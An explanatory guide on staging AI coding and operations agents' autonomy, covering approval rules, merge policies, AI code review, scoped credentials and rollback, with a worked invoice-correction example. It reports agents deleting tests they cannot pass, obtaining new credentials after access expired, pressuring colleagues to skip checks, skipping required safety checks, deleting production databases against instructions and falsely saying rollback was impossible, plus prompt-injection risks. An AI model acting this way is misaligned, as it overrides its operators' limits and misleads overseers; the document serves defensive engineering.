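Written rules reduce approval fatigue only if they settle decisions without asking the user. In Yan's experiment, one group set their own rules for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them during the simulated day.

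The group that set rules blocked only 40% of the actions that went beyond the task, compared with 60% in the group that reviewed every action. Of the 148 such actions that ran, participants had personally approved 133. Perhaps setting the rules made them feel they had already dealt with the risk, though the experiment can't confirm that. The "never" rules blocked all 31 actions they covered.

In a third group, a model reviewed the actions first and referred the doubtful ones to a person. It referred all seven actions that went beyond the task, but participants approved 46% of them. So this kind of check still depends on the person's judgment. The participants were ordinary people arranging a simulated trip, and a database administrator might well be stricter. But if an agent should never empty the invoice table, the company's rules should block that action rather than send it to a person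 for approval.

Wu and colleagues asked developers how much autonomy they gave agents in 11 kinds of work, such as planning, testing and security. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in their answers, while differences between kinds of work explained only 2.1%. When developers decide individually, they seem to follow their own habits more than the risk of the task. Under staged autonomy, risk has to matter more than habit, so the team has to agree on the approval rules together, as Wu and colleagues also recommend.

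PegasusAI Studio follows a common policy of letting the agent edit files in project folders freely but requiring approval before it submits workflows. Thareja, Rynge and colleagues (2026) call this default setting "approve" in *Pegasus AI Studio*. Under a stricter setting, "assist", the agent only makes suggestions. Under "autopilot", it would act without confirmation, but the operators haven't moved any class of action to this setting because they don't yet have evidence that it would be reliable.

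The policy places the prompt at submission because submitting a workflow uses shared computers, whereas an agent can edit one dozens of times using only the scientist's own files. This needn't slow the work much. When two attempts to reconstruct images of a black hole failed, the agent found the cause, repaired the software with the user's approval and resubmitted the workflow. The successful run finished less than an hour after the first failure. The platform's users have so far mostly been its developers and collaborators who know the system well, and it is unclear whether busier or less expert users would read the prompts.

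### What to leave to a person

A team can save people's attention for the few actions that need it. On the invoice job, a classifier can decide whether to allow the occasional command that is neither harmless nor critical, such as downloading a software package that the project doesn't already use. The person who approves the correction of the stored invoices should see what the script will do as well as its name, for example that it will change the tax on 412 invoices, 37 of which customers have already paid.

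People may not read such prompts even when there are only a few, but they lose their main excuse for skipping them. It also becomes practical to spend half a minute on each, as Hossain and colleagues' volunteers did with the fuller displays. Reviewing a whole pull request is a different task because the reviewer judges finished code rather than an action about to happen.

A classifier is a clear improvement for a developer who has switched off all permission checks, but Anthropic concedes that it is "arguably a regression" for one who reads every request carefully. In the announcement that made auto mode the default, Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

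## Controlled automation: triggered runs, review and merging

At the controlled automation stage, an event or a schedule starts the agent, and nobody has to be present while it works. The team writes rules in advance for which tasks the agent may finish alone and which it must leave for a person. The rules also have to cover what happens when the agent gets stuck, for example when it keeps running into blocked commands, because there may be no developer available to help. The safest choice is usually to end the run and leave the unfinished work on its branch.

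KubeStellar Console, an open-source dashboard for managing server clusters, uses several triggers. Its only maintainer, who built it with two coding agents, describes the setup on the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF) website. One automated process scans four repositories for new work every 15 minutes. Another checks the live site's usage data every hour and files a bug report when errors jump.

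The trigger also determines who can give the agent text to read. A weekly schedule needs no input from strangers, but if every new bug report starts a run, anyone who can file a report can attempt prompt injection. A company can reduce this risk by having an employee read each report and add a label to start the run.

### Four steps that a team can automate separately

Opening, testing, reviewing and merging a pull request are separate steps, and a team can automate any of them without the others. Unlike testing, reviewing includes judging whether the change is worth making.

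In GitLab's *AI-Assisted Development Playbook*, written for the code-hosting company's own developers, agents write changes, and automated tests and an AI reviewer check them, but a person still reviews each change before it merges. At Meta, some scripted changes, such as reorganising the same lines in thousands of files, merge without individual review once engineers have approved the script, according to *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026). For some changes that people write at Meta, the author merges first and a colleague reviews afterwards.

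Tests matter more when nobody reads the code. The KubeStellar maintainer spent four weeks adding 32 sets of tests that run every night, and tests now cover 91% of the code. Over 82 days, about 81% of pull requests were good enough to merge, and bug reports typically led to merged fixes in around half an hour. These are one person's figures for their own project, and they don't show how many merged changes were faulty. A fix merged within half an hour has presumably not been through the nightly tests yet. Results also varied widely between categories of work. In one category, only 11 pull requests merged and 129 were closed, so the system stopped spending time on it.

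An unreliable test can undermine the arrangement. One of KubeStellar's tests passed only about 85% of the time because of a timing problem, so it blocked good changes at random. A correct change that had to pass ten such tests would pass all of them about one time in five. Rerunning a test until it passes doesn't solve this, because it also gives faulty changes more chances to pass.

Agents can also weaken the tests. GitLab recommends an automated check that fails if the number of tests goes down, since agents are known to delete tests they can't pass. But the check would miss an agent that changes the expected tax from 67 cents back to 66, because the number of tests stays the same. GitLab's sample version also skips the comparison if the file holding the previous count is missing, so an agent that could delete that file could delete tests without failing the check. The team therefore has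 to prevent the agent from changing or deleting the checks and their settings.

### A merge policy for dependency updates

Most programs rely on outside software packages, or dependencies, whose developers regularly publish new versions. Installing these updates is repetitive and tests can largely check the results, so it is a natural first task to automate. GitLab's playbook suggests running an update tool such as Renovate or Dependabot every week. The table shows an example update policy for the invoice company, next to its rules for login code.

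| | Routine dependency updates | Login code |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Every Monday at 9 a.m. | A developer assigns the task |
| Allowed changes | The two files that list packages and their exact versions; only bug-fix releases at least seven days old | The files in a plan that a security engineer has approved |
| Size limit | One package per pull request; five merges a week | 200 changed lines |
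| Required tests | Full test suite, scans for vulnerabilities and passwords, the two hand-calculated tax results | The same, plus tests of wrong passwords, expired sessions and locked accounts |
| What calls a person | A failed check, a new package, an urgent security release, or any package that handles logins, payments or encryption | Every change |
| Who may merge | The code-hosting server, four hours after all checks pass, unless a developer objects | A security engineer, after a second developer has approved |
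| How to stop it | Any developer can switch off the schedule; a single reverted update switches it off automatically | Either reviewer can close the pull request |

The agent never has permission to merge. The server merges when the conditions are met, and the agent can't relax them because it may change only two files, neither of which contains the policy. The seven-day wait gives other users time to discover that a release is faulty or malicious. It would also delay an urgent security fix, so a person decides whether to install one sooner. The run starts at nine so that people are awake to object.

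Changing a version number hardly requires AI, and older update tools already do it. An agent is more useful when a new version breaks something and the company's own code has to change too. But such a change touches other files, so under this policy it goes to a person, and only the simplest work merges automatically.

Login code needs stricter rules because tests cover only the cases someone thought of, and attackers look for others. A fault could expose every customer's account, and undoing the merge would not recover stolen data. AI reviewers may also give security too little attention. In a sample of 2,000 AI reviews, *From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026) found that security made up 2.0% of what they raised, compared with 19.1% for human reviewers. Engineers acted on the AI's security comments about as often as on people's, so the main problem was how few the AI made.

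A new version of a login package could fit in either of the two columns. It changes only a version number in the company's repository, but it can change who gets into an account, so the policy excludes such packages from automatic merging. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) proposes a fast lane for low-risk changes and a strict one for changes such as reworking a login database. It warns that a change in the wrong lane could skip the review it needs, and suggests checking the sorting as well as the code.

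### Sorting changes by risk at Meta

Meta's automatic review system, RADAR, has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged more than 331,000 of them. Many come from an agent that follows stored prompts, each for one kind of maintenance, such as removing unused code. Changes from a prompt can merge without a person only after the prompt has a 60-day record with no production incidents, few reverted or rejected changes, and enough merged changes to judge it by. Each prompt has a daily limit, and Meta permanently blocks prompts that have caused incidents or that target sensitive areas.

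Every change from an approved prompt must then pass three checks:

1. Fixed rules exclude certain code, including anything subject to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the US law on company financial reporting.
2. A statistical model scores the risk. Only the safest 20% of changes qualify, or the safest 50% for prompts with a strong record.
3. An AI reviewer reads the code and must be at least 8 out of 10 confident that it is safe, with no sign of risk.

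The change merges after a delay in which a person can still reject it. No single check would be enough. For example, according to Adams and colleagues, the statistical model flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The other 40% would be among the changes it does not flag.

Changes that RADAR reviewed were reverted a third as often as other changes and caused incidents one-fiftieth as often. But RADAR selects changes because they look safe, so they should do better than the rest with or without human review. The rates also include about 204,000 changes that RADAR reviewed but didn't merge itself. The results show that Meta can automate a large share of its reviews without an obvious rise in failures, but not that automatic review is safer than human review of the same changes.

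### When agents produce more than people can review

Teams are automating reviews largely because they can't keep up. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer with AI. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. AI may not account for all of this increase. The study's main estimate is that adopting and using the tools raised a developer's output about 1.5 times.

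The company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many pull requests but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share that people approved without any comment stayed at about half.

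The share of pull requests that reverted earlier work fell slightly. This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, and He and colleagues claim no more than that. A team reverts a change only if somebody notices a fault and chooses to undo the change rather than fix the fault. Problems such as code that is hard to maintain may take years to show up and rarely lead to a revert.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar pattern in public AI research repositories from 224 organisations. Someone other than the author had reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, but the rate for AI-written ones was typically about 8 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when the figures were weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few very active people account for it. Among contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", the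 review rate was below 30%.

Agents can produce more pull requests than a team has time to review. Suppose the invoice company has six developers who can each spend five hours a week on reviews, and a careful review takes half an hour. Together they can review 60 pull requests a week. If agents raise output from 50 to 100 pull requests a week, reviewing them all would take 50 hours, but the team has only 30. It would have to leave 40 unread or cut each review to 18 minutes.

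Now suppose 25 of the 100 pull requests are routine updates that can merge under the written policy. The other 75 still need 37.5 hours of review, so the team is 7.5 hours short. If AI comments cut the average review to 24 minutes, the 75 would just fit, but in the survey by Newman and colleagues, people who used AI for review had no less trouble keeping up. Unless reviews get faster, the team can handle 85 pull requests a week, 60 with human review and 25 without, and should limit its agents to that number. The limit is easy to set, and the team loses little by it, since unreviewed changes waiting in a queue help nobody.

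Good preparation doesn't remove the limit on how much code engineers can review. GitLab's playbook praises a project in which four engineers produced a 135,000-line program, 95% of it AI-generated, in two weeks. If all the code dates from those weeks, each engineer would have had to review about 3,400 lines every working day.

### The two-person rule when an agent writes the code

Under a two-person rule, one person writes each change to the main version and another must approve it. The second person may catch a mistake, and anyone who wants to sabotage the program needs an accomplice or a second account. Afterwards, at least two people know something about the change.

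Two people are involved when a developer requests a change, an agent writes it and a colleague approves it. If a second agent approves it instead, only the developer is involved. If a schedule starts the run and a second agent approves the change, no one is involved. A repository that counts accounts rather than people may treat all three cases as properly approved.

AI review of agent-written pull requests is still fairly uncommon on GitHub, but it grew quickly in 2025. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) identified 2.8 million agent-written pull requests and found an AI review on 248,641 of them, or 8.8%. The same product wrote and reviewed the code in 208,145 cases, and a different product reviewed it in 45,269 (some pull requests had both kinds of review). People may also have reviewed these pull requests.

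An agent can also put pressure on human reviewers. In *Prompt to Prod*, a talk about software development at the gaming company Roblox, Swerdlow describes an engineer at an AI company who left an agent working overnight. The agent messaged the engineer's colleagues in the engineer's name, asking them to merge its pull request and skip the checks. If agents have their own accounts, colleagues can at least see that such a request comes from an agent.

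### Whether an AI review can count as the second approval

The best argument for counting an AI review is that AI reviewers now catch many bugs that people miss. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He et al., 2026) tested review agents on changes that had introduced 1,000 known bugs in public projects. Human reviewers had caught half of these bugs before merging and missed the other half, which were found later. With five comments per review, the best agent, running Claude Opus 5, found 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed.

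The agent therefore found about 72 of every 100 bugs, and human reviewers found 50. The human figure is 50 because the researchers chose equal numbers of bugs that reviewers had caught and missed, although they found a similar split in the projects' histories. A team that replaced its reviewers with this agent would find more bugs but miss about 10 of the 50 that people had caught. Using both would find 82. Agents are also improving fast, since Claude Opus 4.6 had found only 47.7% five months earlier. But they did much worse on one company's private code, partly because fewer of its bugs were visible in the changed lines alone.

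Roblox has already replaced human review with AI review for what Swerdlow calls a "small subset" of production changes, mainly experiments on its home page. The compliance team refused at first. To persuade it, Swerdlow's team showed that code authors accepted 68% to 70% of the AI's suggestions, compared with 55% of those from people. The AI reviewer uses rules drawn from past reviews, which amount to 1.7 million comments on 700,000 pull requests, according to Roblox (2026). This probably helps explain why its suggestions were accepted so much more often than the 16.6% that Zhong and colleagues found in public projects. However, an acceptance rate doesn't measure how many bugs the reviewer missed, which matters most when nobody else reviews the change.

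Reviewing changes before a merge is also harder for an AI than these figures suggest, because obviously broken changes have already failed the tests. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, tested three Claude 5.5 models on 90 agent-written patches that had passed a benchmark's tests. Stricter checks showed that 55 were wrong. Opus 5.5 accepted 67% of the wrong patches at low effort and 45% at high effort, and no model accepted fewer at any setting. Some of the 55 may have been good enough, because for 32 of them the original bug report may not have required what the stricter checks tested.

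By a rough calculation, such a reviewer would roughly halve the number of bad merges. In the Django web framework, which all the patches were for, about 17% of agent-written patches that pass the ordinary tests fail the stricter ones. If the reviewer accepts 45% of these and wrongly rejects about 9% of the correct patches, which was the average in the experiment, about 9% of the patches it accepts will be wrong. The reduction is well worth a few cents per review, but many bad patches would still be merged. Shen and colleagues didn't test people on the same patches, and a tired person who approves without comment might do worse.

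Two reviewers also help less if they make the same mistakes. If each misses 30% of bugs, both miss only 9% when their mistakes are independent, but still 30% when they always miss the same bugs. *The Specification as Quality Gate* argues that models from the same family are likely to share blind spots because they share training data and design. Using another company's model may help, but not if both models lack the same information, such as the invoice company's rounding rule. Models may also be lenient towards their own work. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) found that models rated their own patches as more correct than identical ones attributed to other models, although *Style, Not Self* (2026) traces much of models' apparent preference for their own code to its surface style.

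It makes more sense to treat an AI review as another automated check, with its own miss rate, and to keep the second approval for a person. For low-risk classes of change, the team can drop the second approval and say so in its rules. The same changes would merge, but nobody would later think two people had checked them. One rule would replace hundreds of individual approvals, so changing it should require two people.

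Replacing human reviewers would also leave fewer people who understand the program. Swerdlow expects AI to match people at finding bugs and enforcing standards, but concedes that keeping engineers familiar with the code is a separate, unsolved problem.

### The invoice fix overnight

Suppose a customer complains about the still-unfixed rounding fault on a Thursday evening. A support employee labels the complaint "invoice bug", which starts the agent on a disposable machine with no production credentials. The finance team's rounding rule is in the repository. Following GitLab's advice to begin with a failing test, the agent writes one for three items at $1.12, corrects the calculation and opens a pull request. The full test suite passes, and a second model checks the change against that rule and finds no problems.

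The change doesn't merge overnight, because only dependency updates may merge without a person. If tax fixes could too, the two hand-calculated results would catch this particular fault, but not errors in refunds or in invoices with more than one tax rate. At many companies, a merge would send such errors straight to customers' bills. On Friday morning, a developer reviews the finished pull request and merges it, and the agent has still saved the company most of a day.

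On a Monday a few weeks later, the agent proposes updating the package that handles the program's decimal arithmetic to a bug-fix release. The new version drops fractions of a cent where the old one rounded them, so the result for three items at $1.13 no longer matches the one calculated by hand, and the test fails. The server doesn't merge the update, and a developer takes over.

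## Narrow tasks in and near production

Merging and deploying the rounding fix stops new invoices from being a cent off, but the incorrect old ones are still in the database. Correcting them, finding out why a payment page is slow, and restarting a server that has run out of memory all require working on the live system.

A task is production-adjacent if the agent reads production systems, prepares a change to them or makes a tightly limited change, but has no general permission to alter them. The table orders five kinds of task by how much a mistake could damage live systems.

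| Task | Permission | Approval | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading logs | Read named logs, with passwords and customer data removed | The team approves the access once | Nothing to undo, but nobody can recall text that has leaked |
| Diagnosing a fault | Read named live data and settings for a limited time | The team, or the data's owner if the data is sensitive | Cancel the query and revoke the credential |
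| Preparing a change | Write a plan or a script on a branch; no write access to production | None to draft it; a reviewer before anyone uses it | Discard the draft |
| Running a prepared, reversible action | One operation from a fixed list, on one named target | A named person who sees the target and the expected effect | A tested reverse action |
| Changing live data | Named columns in named rows, through a separate program | The person responsible for the data, who approves the exact values | Saved old values, plus corrections for anything already sent out |

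This order doesn't account for the risk of leaks. An agent can often prepare a change using only code and made-up data, so drafting may threaten customers' privacy less than diagnosis does. Engineers at Microsoft describe two mistakes that Azure SRE Agent, the company's agent for keeping cloud services running, made while only trying to read. In one case, it needed the text in a screenshot but had no tool for reading images, so it uploaded the screenshot to a free public service. The screenshot was a test image, but it could have held customer data. In another investigation, the agent found a customer's password in a repository, quoted it in its findings and saved it to its memory with a note never to use it. Despite the note, the password was now in two more places that nobody would think to clean.

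Reading data can also slow a live system. A query that scans every invoice uses database capacity that customers' requests need, so it is better to run it on a continuously updated copy of the database.

Agents can save a lot of time without changing anything. In a post about its operations agent, AWS says that preview customers and partners reported up to 75% shorter repair times. The agent investigated incidents and wrote plans for fixing them. The 75% figure is a best case published by the company that sells the agent. But much of the work in an incident is finding the cause, and a company can give an agent that work without giving it write access.

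### Credentials for one task

A read-only credential makes the first two rows of the table enforceable only if the agent cannot exchange it for a stronger one. Classmethod's *Safe AWS operations with AI* describes a way to prevent this in Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. The agent investigates with read-only access, and the user types a command to switch to a profile that can make changes. If the model writes the same command in its answer, the profile does not change, because the program treats the model's output as text.

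The stronger access should then expire. AWS publishes a tool for temporary access that ends it when the requested time runs out or when the requester or an approver revokes it. Until then, the user can open several sessions.

AWS Ops Agent, originally called AWS DevOps Agent, ties each credential to a single action. It gained the ability to change AWS resources in August 2026, and Takayama (2026) tested this within days in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*. The standard role that AWS supplies for these changes allows almost everything except managing identities and credentials, but AWS treats the role as an upper limit. A change goes ahead only if the customer's role allows it, the operation is on AWS's list of supported actions, and an operator approves it. AWS then issues a temporary credential for that operation and those resources.

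Takayama first broke a test application by deleting a firewall rule. The agent found the cause and proposed restoring the rule, but it couldn't do so because the operation wasn't on AWS's list, even though the role allowed it. In a second test, a network route was missing. The agent asked for approval, Takayama gave it, and the application recovered. Even with approval, the agent refuses to delete resources such as databases and storage, because AWS thinks people should do that themselves, with their own credentials.

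Microsoft's engineers go further and keep real credentials away from the agent. They started doing this after an agent whose access had expired obtained a new credential by itself. Now a tool in the agent's sandbox receives a meaningless placeholder. A program outside the sandbox swaps it for a real credential, which works for one request, to one destination, for one approved operation.

### Separating the plan from its execution

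An agent that plans and acts in the same loop can change its plan partway through. To prevent this, the agent can write the whole plan to a file for a person to review before any step runs. A separate program with its own credential can then carry out exactly what the file contains. Hostile text that appears in a log during the run can't add a step, because no model reads the log to decide what to do next.

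Microsoft's engineers object that if people approve only the plan, everything after it runs unchecked. That is true when an agent executes the plan, since it can replan between any two steps. It is much less of a problem when ordinary code executes it, because the code can't depart from the plan people approved.

A plan can still go out of date between approval and execution, so it also needs conditions for stopping. Microsoft's engineers describe an agent that was supposed to complete five safety checks before shutting down a virtual machine. Once, the logging service failed after the agent had completed only three. The agent matched the situation to an earlier one where a shutdown had been safe, and shut the machine down anyway. It had the authority to do so, and the approval policy didn't cover the route it used.

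The five checks were instructions to a model, which could skip them. A program that carries out shutdowns could instead require five recent passing results and treat a missing result as a failure, so it would not run with only three.

AWS's agent can also run a plan one stage at a time. In December 2026, AWS added instructions for doing this, and for stopping a plan and rolling back its changes (*Document history*, 2026). Pausing between stages lets the operator check that one change worked before the next builds on it.

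### A fixed list of operations

Intuit, which makes the tax program TurboTax and the accounting program QuickBooks, uses an agent to help engineers with failover, a more drastic step than a restart. In a failover, engineers move a service that has failed in one region's data centres to another region. *How Intuit built an agentic disaster recovery assistant with Amazon Bedrock*, which Intuit wrote with AWS, explains how the agent helps.

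In its example, an engineer types "Failover payments-gateway in production". The model chooses one of three operations (list the recovery procedures, start a failover or check its status) and enters the service and the environment. Ordinary code then checks the names against a list of known services and regions, checks that the service is ready and that company policy allows the move, and opens a change record. It then starts a procedure that the service's owners have already written. The procedure adds computing capacity in the second region, makes the database copy there the main one, prepares its temporary storage, and redirects the traffic.

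The model has no credentials and no network connection to the recovery system, so it can't add steps. Its instructions also forbid it to retry a failed step or improvise an alternative, and the surrounding program ends any request that takes too many rounds. Since repeated failovers could cause an outage, the system removes duplicate requests and makes each service wait before it can fail over again.

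During a change freeze, such as the one in tax season, Intuit requires an incident number or an emergency justification of 24 to 100 characters for a failover. The model is instructed to ask the engineer for one. But a model could easily write a plausible 24-character justification itself, so this requirement is weak on its own. Intuit also requires explicit human approval to override a freeze, which is a much better safeguard if the code enforces it.

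Intuit says the model decides what to do and the code determines how. This guarantees that a failover runs as written, but not that it moves the right service. If two services on the list have similar names, the check passes either one, so the person who approves the failover has to see the target clearly. Intuit says teams have used the agent for eight months but gives no figures for how often the model picks the wrong service or procedure. The time saving it reports, from several hours to about 20 minutes, came from the older, non-AI recovery system underneath. The agent mainly saves people from looking up which procedure to use.

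A fixed list can't cover a fault that nobody foresaw. In Takayama's first test, the agent couldn't make the right repair, even though it was obvious and harmless. This limitation seems acceptable in production, because the agent can give its diagnosis to an engineer, who makes the change.

### What "Review mode" covers

Microsoft's *Run Modes* describes two main settings for Azure SRE Agent. In Review mode, the agent investigates a problem, proposes a fix and waits for an administrator to approve or deny it. In Autonomous mode, it makes the change and reports afterwards. Microsoft recommends Review for production incidents and Autonomous for test systems and routine reports.

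The defaults don't follow that recommendation. A new agent starts in Review mode, but this general setting applies only where no mode is set for a particular plan or task. Incident response plans and scheduled tasks default to Autonomous. Agents start with read-only access, but once a team grants write access, an agent whose general setting is Review could still restart a live server overnight.

Review mode also covers only changes to Azure infrastructure, so the agent can send an email or post a message without anyone clicking "Approve". For the invoice company, an email to several hundred customers would be harder to undo than a restart that causes a minute's downtime. Administrators can control these actions with separate rules that allow, deny or require approval for each tool, according to Microsoft's guide to tool access policies.

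If the agent lacks a permission, it asks for temporary access to act on a user's behalf, according to Microsoft. An administrator in a hurry could agree, giving the agent temporary use of a permission that the team had deliberately withheld.

Microsoft says that in both modes the agent doesn't run delete commands or commands for the service that stores passwords and keys, and that it can't change resources locked as read-only. But Microsoft's examples of permitted changes include giving a person or program a new role, which AWS's standard role for its own agent doesn't allow. An agent would need unusually high permissions to assign roles on Azure, and there is little reason to grant them.

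Blocking a command isn't enough if an agent can get the same effect another way. Microsoft's engineers recently fixed a gap that let agents use one tool to perform an action that was blocked in another. A credential without permission to delete would have stopped the action in both tools.

The same engineers argue against requiring human approval for every action. They write that if each useful action needs a click, a person is still operating the system one step at a time. They are building a checker outside the agent that scores each action by what it does, what it affects and how good the evidence for it is. The agent could then restart a disposable test machine on its own but would need a person's approval to restart a critical server. They say this part of the design is the least settled. For now, by their description, the agent can read freely in production, needs approval to make changes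 and cannot delete anything, which is stricter than the product's default for incident plans.

Requiring approval delays the response when a live service has used 94% of its memory at 3:47 in the morning, the time in one of Microsoft's examples, and the engineer is asleep. But if restarting the service at that point is always right, a few lines of ordinary code can do it. An agent is worth having when the right action depends on the circumstances, and a second opinion helps most in those cases.

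### Gradual release, rollback and stopping

To release a new version of a program to a small share of users first, engineers often use a feature flag, a switch that turns part of the program on for chosen users without another deployment. AWS describes connecting its agent to a feature-flag service so the agent can recommend which flags to use while engineers make the decisions.

Suppose the invoice company issues 2,000 invoices a day and sends 2% of them, or 40, through the new tax calculation, which gets one invoice in 50 wrong because it mishandles those with two tax rates. The chance that a day's 40 invoices include at least one with this error is 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55%. For a 95% chance, the company needs about 150 invoices, which takes nearly four days. If it extends the release to all invoices after an hour, it will have learned almost nothing about this fault.

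The company also needs a check that independently recalculates the tax on invoices. A wrong tax amount doesn't crash the program or slow it down, so the usual monitoring would show a healthy release.

The same approach works for servers. AWS's *Run automated operations at scale* describes limits on how many machines may change at once and how many errors are allowed before the run stops. If ten machines change at a time and the run stops at the first error, a fault that shows up immediately can break at most ten machines, even in a fleet of thousands.

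Automatic rollback restores the previous version when a measurement, such as the share of failed payments, crosses a set limit. Ordinary code should trigger the rollback, because the agent may be causing the problem. For code, AWS's *OPS06-BP01 Plan for unsuccessful changes* advises keeping changes small and making sure that a rollback returns the code to a known good state. Older AWS guidance, *Recover from failed changes*, warns that "not all changes are reversible" and says that whoever approves a change should accept this risk when approving it, so the approver has to know which part can't be undone.

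A stop control prevents the agent's next action. It should revoke the agent's credentials and halt the program that executes its plans, because the agent might not obey a message asking it to stop. The Next Web reported that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, argued in October 2026 that companies should treat an advanced model like any powerful insider who might make mistakes or be compromised, and that an authorised person should always be able to stop one mid-task. The comparison is useful because companies already limit what trusted employees can do alone, without accusing them of anything. It is less useful when considering speed, because an agent can take hundreds of actions in one incident, and PocketOS lost its database to a single command.

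### The Kiro outage

In December 2025 part of AWS stopped working after engineers let the coding agent Kiro make changes to it, the Financial Times reported in February 2026, citing people familiar with the matter. According to Reuters's summary of the report, the interruption lasted 13 hours and began when the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment". One source told the newspaper that engineers had let the agent resolve a problem without intervention, and that the outages were "small but entirely foreseeable" (both remarks are quoted in TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*).

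Amazon replied in a public statement that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", not AI. The interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers their AWS spending, in one of 39 regions, and Amazon received no customer inquiries about it. A spokesperson quoted in PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool* said that by default Kiro requests authorisation before acting. But the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", according to Amazon's response in the Financial Times article *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*. Amazon also called the report's claim of a second outage "entirely false".

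The two accounts of the December event conflict less than their headlines suggest. In its statement, Amazon doesn't deny that Kiro made the change or deleted the environment. It calls the interruption brief but gives no duration, so it doesn't directly contradict the 13-hour figure. The accounts differ mostly on what counts as the cause. Amazon says the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. Gizmodo accepts that a person could have made the error, but points out that in this case an AI agent did.

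The role's permissions, which allowed the deletion, and the agent's choice to use it as a repair both seem to have mattered. Deleting and rebuilding is a normal fix for a disposable test environment, but a careful engineer with the same role might have hesitated to try it on a live one. The role was easier to fix in advance than the agent's judgment, and a narrower one would have blocked the deletion and returned an error.

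Amazon says its new safeguards include "mandatory peer review for production access". A blog post reproduced by the AI Incident Database claims that a person's change to production would typically have needed a second engineer's approval, but that Kiro's didn't trigger this requirement. In its statement, Amazon doesn't confirm this or specify whether the new review covers each action or only the decision to grant access. If it covers only access, a colleague could approve an engineer's access to Cost Explorer without reviewing a later decision to delete it.

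### Replit and later deletions

Replit, whose agent builds and runs complete applications, had a similar failure in July 2025. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with the agent and had told it to change nothing without permission. The agent deleted the application's production database anyway. It then told him that a rollback was impossible, but he tried one and it worked. An agent's report on the damage it caused is therefore a poor basis for deciding how to recover.

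Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote on X that the deletion was unacceptable and should never have been possible. Replit began automatically separating development databases from production ones, and Masad promised a mode in which the agent could plan and talk but not change anything. Separating the databases is the stronger measure, because the agent had already broken an instruction from Lemkin, but an agent connected only to the development database can't delete the production one.

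Other developers still have to set up that separation themselves. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Claude Opus 5 destroyed a live database it had mistaken for a test one, and that backups restored only part of the data. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by Cyera, which sells protection against such damage, counts 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage without an attacker. The count shows that the well-known cases aren't the only ones, but not how often such failures happen, since that would also require the number of tasks that went well.

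### Correcting the stored invoices

The invoice company's agent starts with a credential that lets it read a copy of the invoice table for one hour. It calculates the tax both ways and finds 412 invoices where the results differ, each by one cent. Customers have already paid 37 of them.

The agent can't write to the live table, so it lists each invoice's number, stored tax and correct tax. A finance manager removes the 37 paid invoices for the finance team to handle separately, because changing them would make customers appear to have underpaid or overpaid by a cent. The team also confirms that local tax rules let the company correct the other 375 in the database instead of issuing new documents. Of these, 240 go up by a cent and 135 go down by a cent, so the total tax should rise by $1.05. The amount is trivial, but a mistake in the program that writes the corrections could damage every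 invoice in the table.

**Backup.** An ordinary program saves the 375 old values where neither the agent nor the correction program can change or delete them. The company also makes a full backup of the database.

For the trial run, a developer restores the full backup on a separate machine, which also tests that the backup works, and runs the correction there. Exactly 375 rows should change, the total should rise by $1.05, and every other column should stay the same. The developer then runs the correction again, which should change nothing because the program writes 67 cents only where it finds 66. A program that simply added a cent would fail this test, because the second run would raise the amount to 68.

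**Row limit.** The program makes its changes in a transaction, a group of changes that the database either keeps or discards as a whole. It changes a row only if the invoice is still unpaid and still holds the old value. It then counts the changed rows and discards all the changes if the count differs from the approved number. If a customer pays an invoice after the approval, the count is one short, so no changes are kept and the agent has to prepare a new list. A looser limit of 500 rows would have let 125 wrong changes through.

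Counting matters because a command can affect far more than its author expects. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* reports one such case. A junction makes a folder stored elsewhere appear inside another, so deleting a folder can also delete files stored outside it. A program that counted the files first and stopped at an unexpected number could have prevented most of the damage.

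The finance manager approves the exact list, the expected total and the method for undoing the change. A developer has separately reviewed the program, since the manager can judge the amounts but probably not the code. The program calculates a digital fingerprint of the approved list, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters the list. It refuses to run on a list with a different fingerprint. The agent may request the run but has no password for the live database.

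The program first corrects ten invoices, and an accountant compares them with results worked out by hand. The program then corrects the other 365 with a new exact limit. A query that the agent didn't write confirms the total.

**Rollback.** That afternoon, the finance manager discovers that 20 of the corrected invoices belong to customers whose contracts specify rounding on each line, so the old amounts were right.

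Reverting the commit that added the correction program would remove the program from the repository, but the 20 invoices would keep their new values because those are stored in the database. Bringing back the old rounding code would affect only invoices calculated from then on, and would make some of them wrong again. Restoring the full backup would recover the old values, but it would also erase every order and payment that had arrived since the morning.

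With the manager's approval, the program uses the saved list to restore the old value on each of the 20 invoices, provided the invoice is unpaid and still holds the new value. It restores 18. Two customers have paid the original amount in the meantime, so an accountant corrects those records by hand. None of the 20 customers has received a wrong notice, because the company had decided to hold all notices until the next morning.

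## Audit trails and accountability

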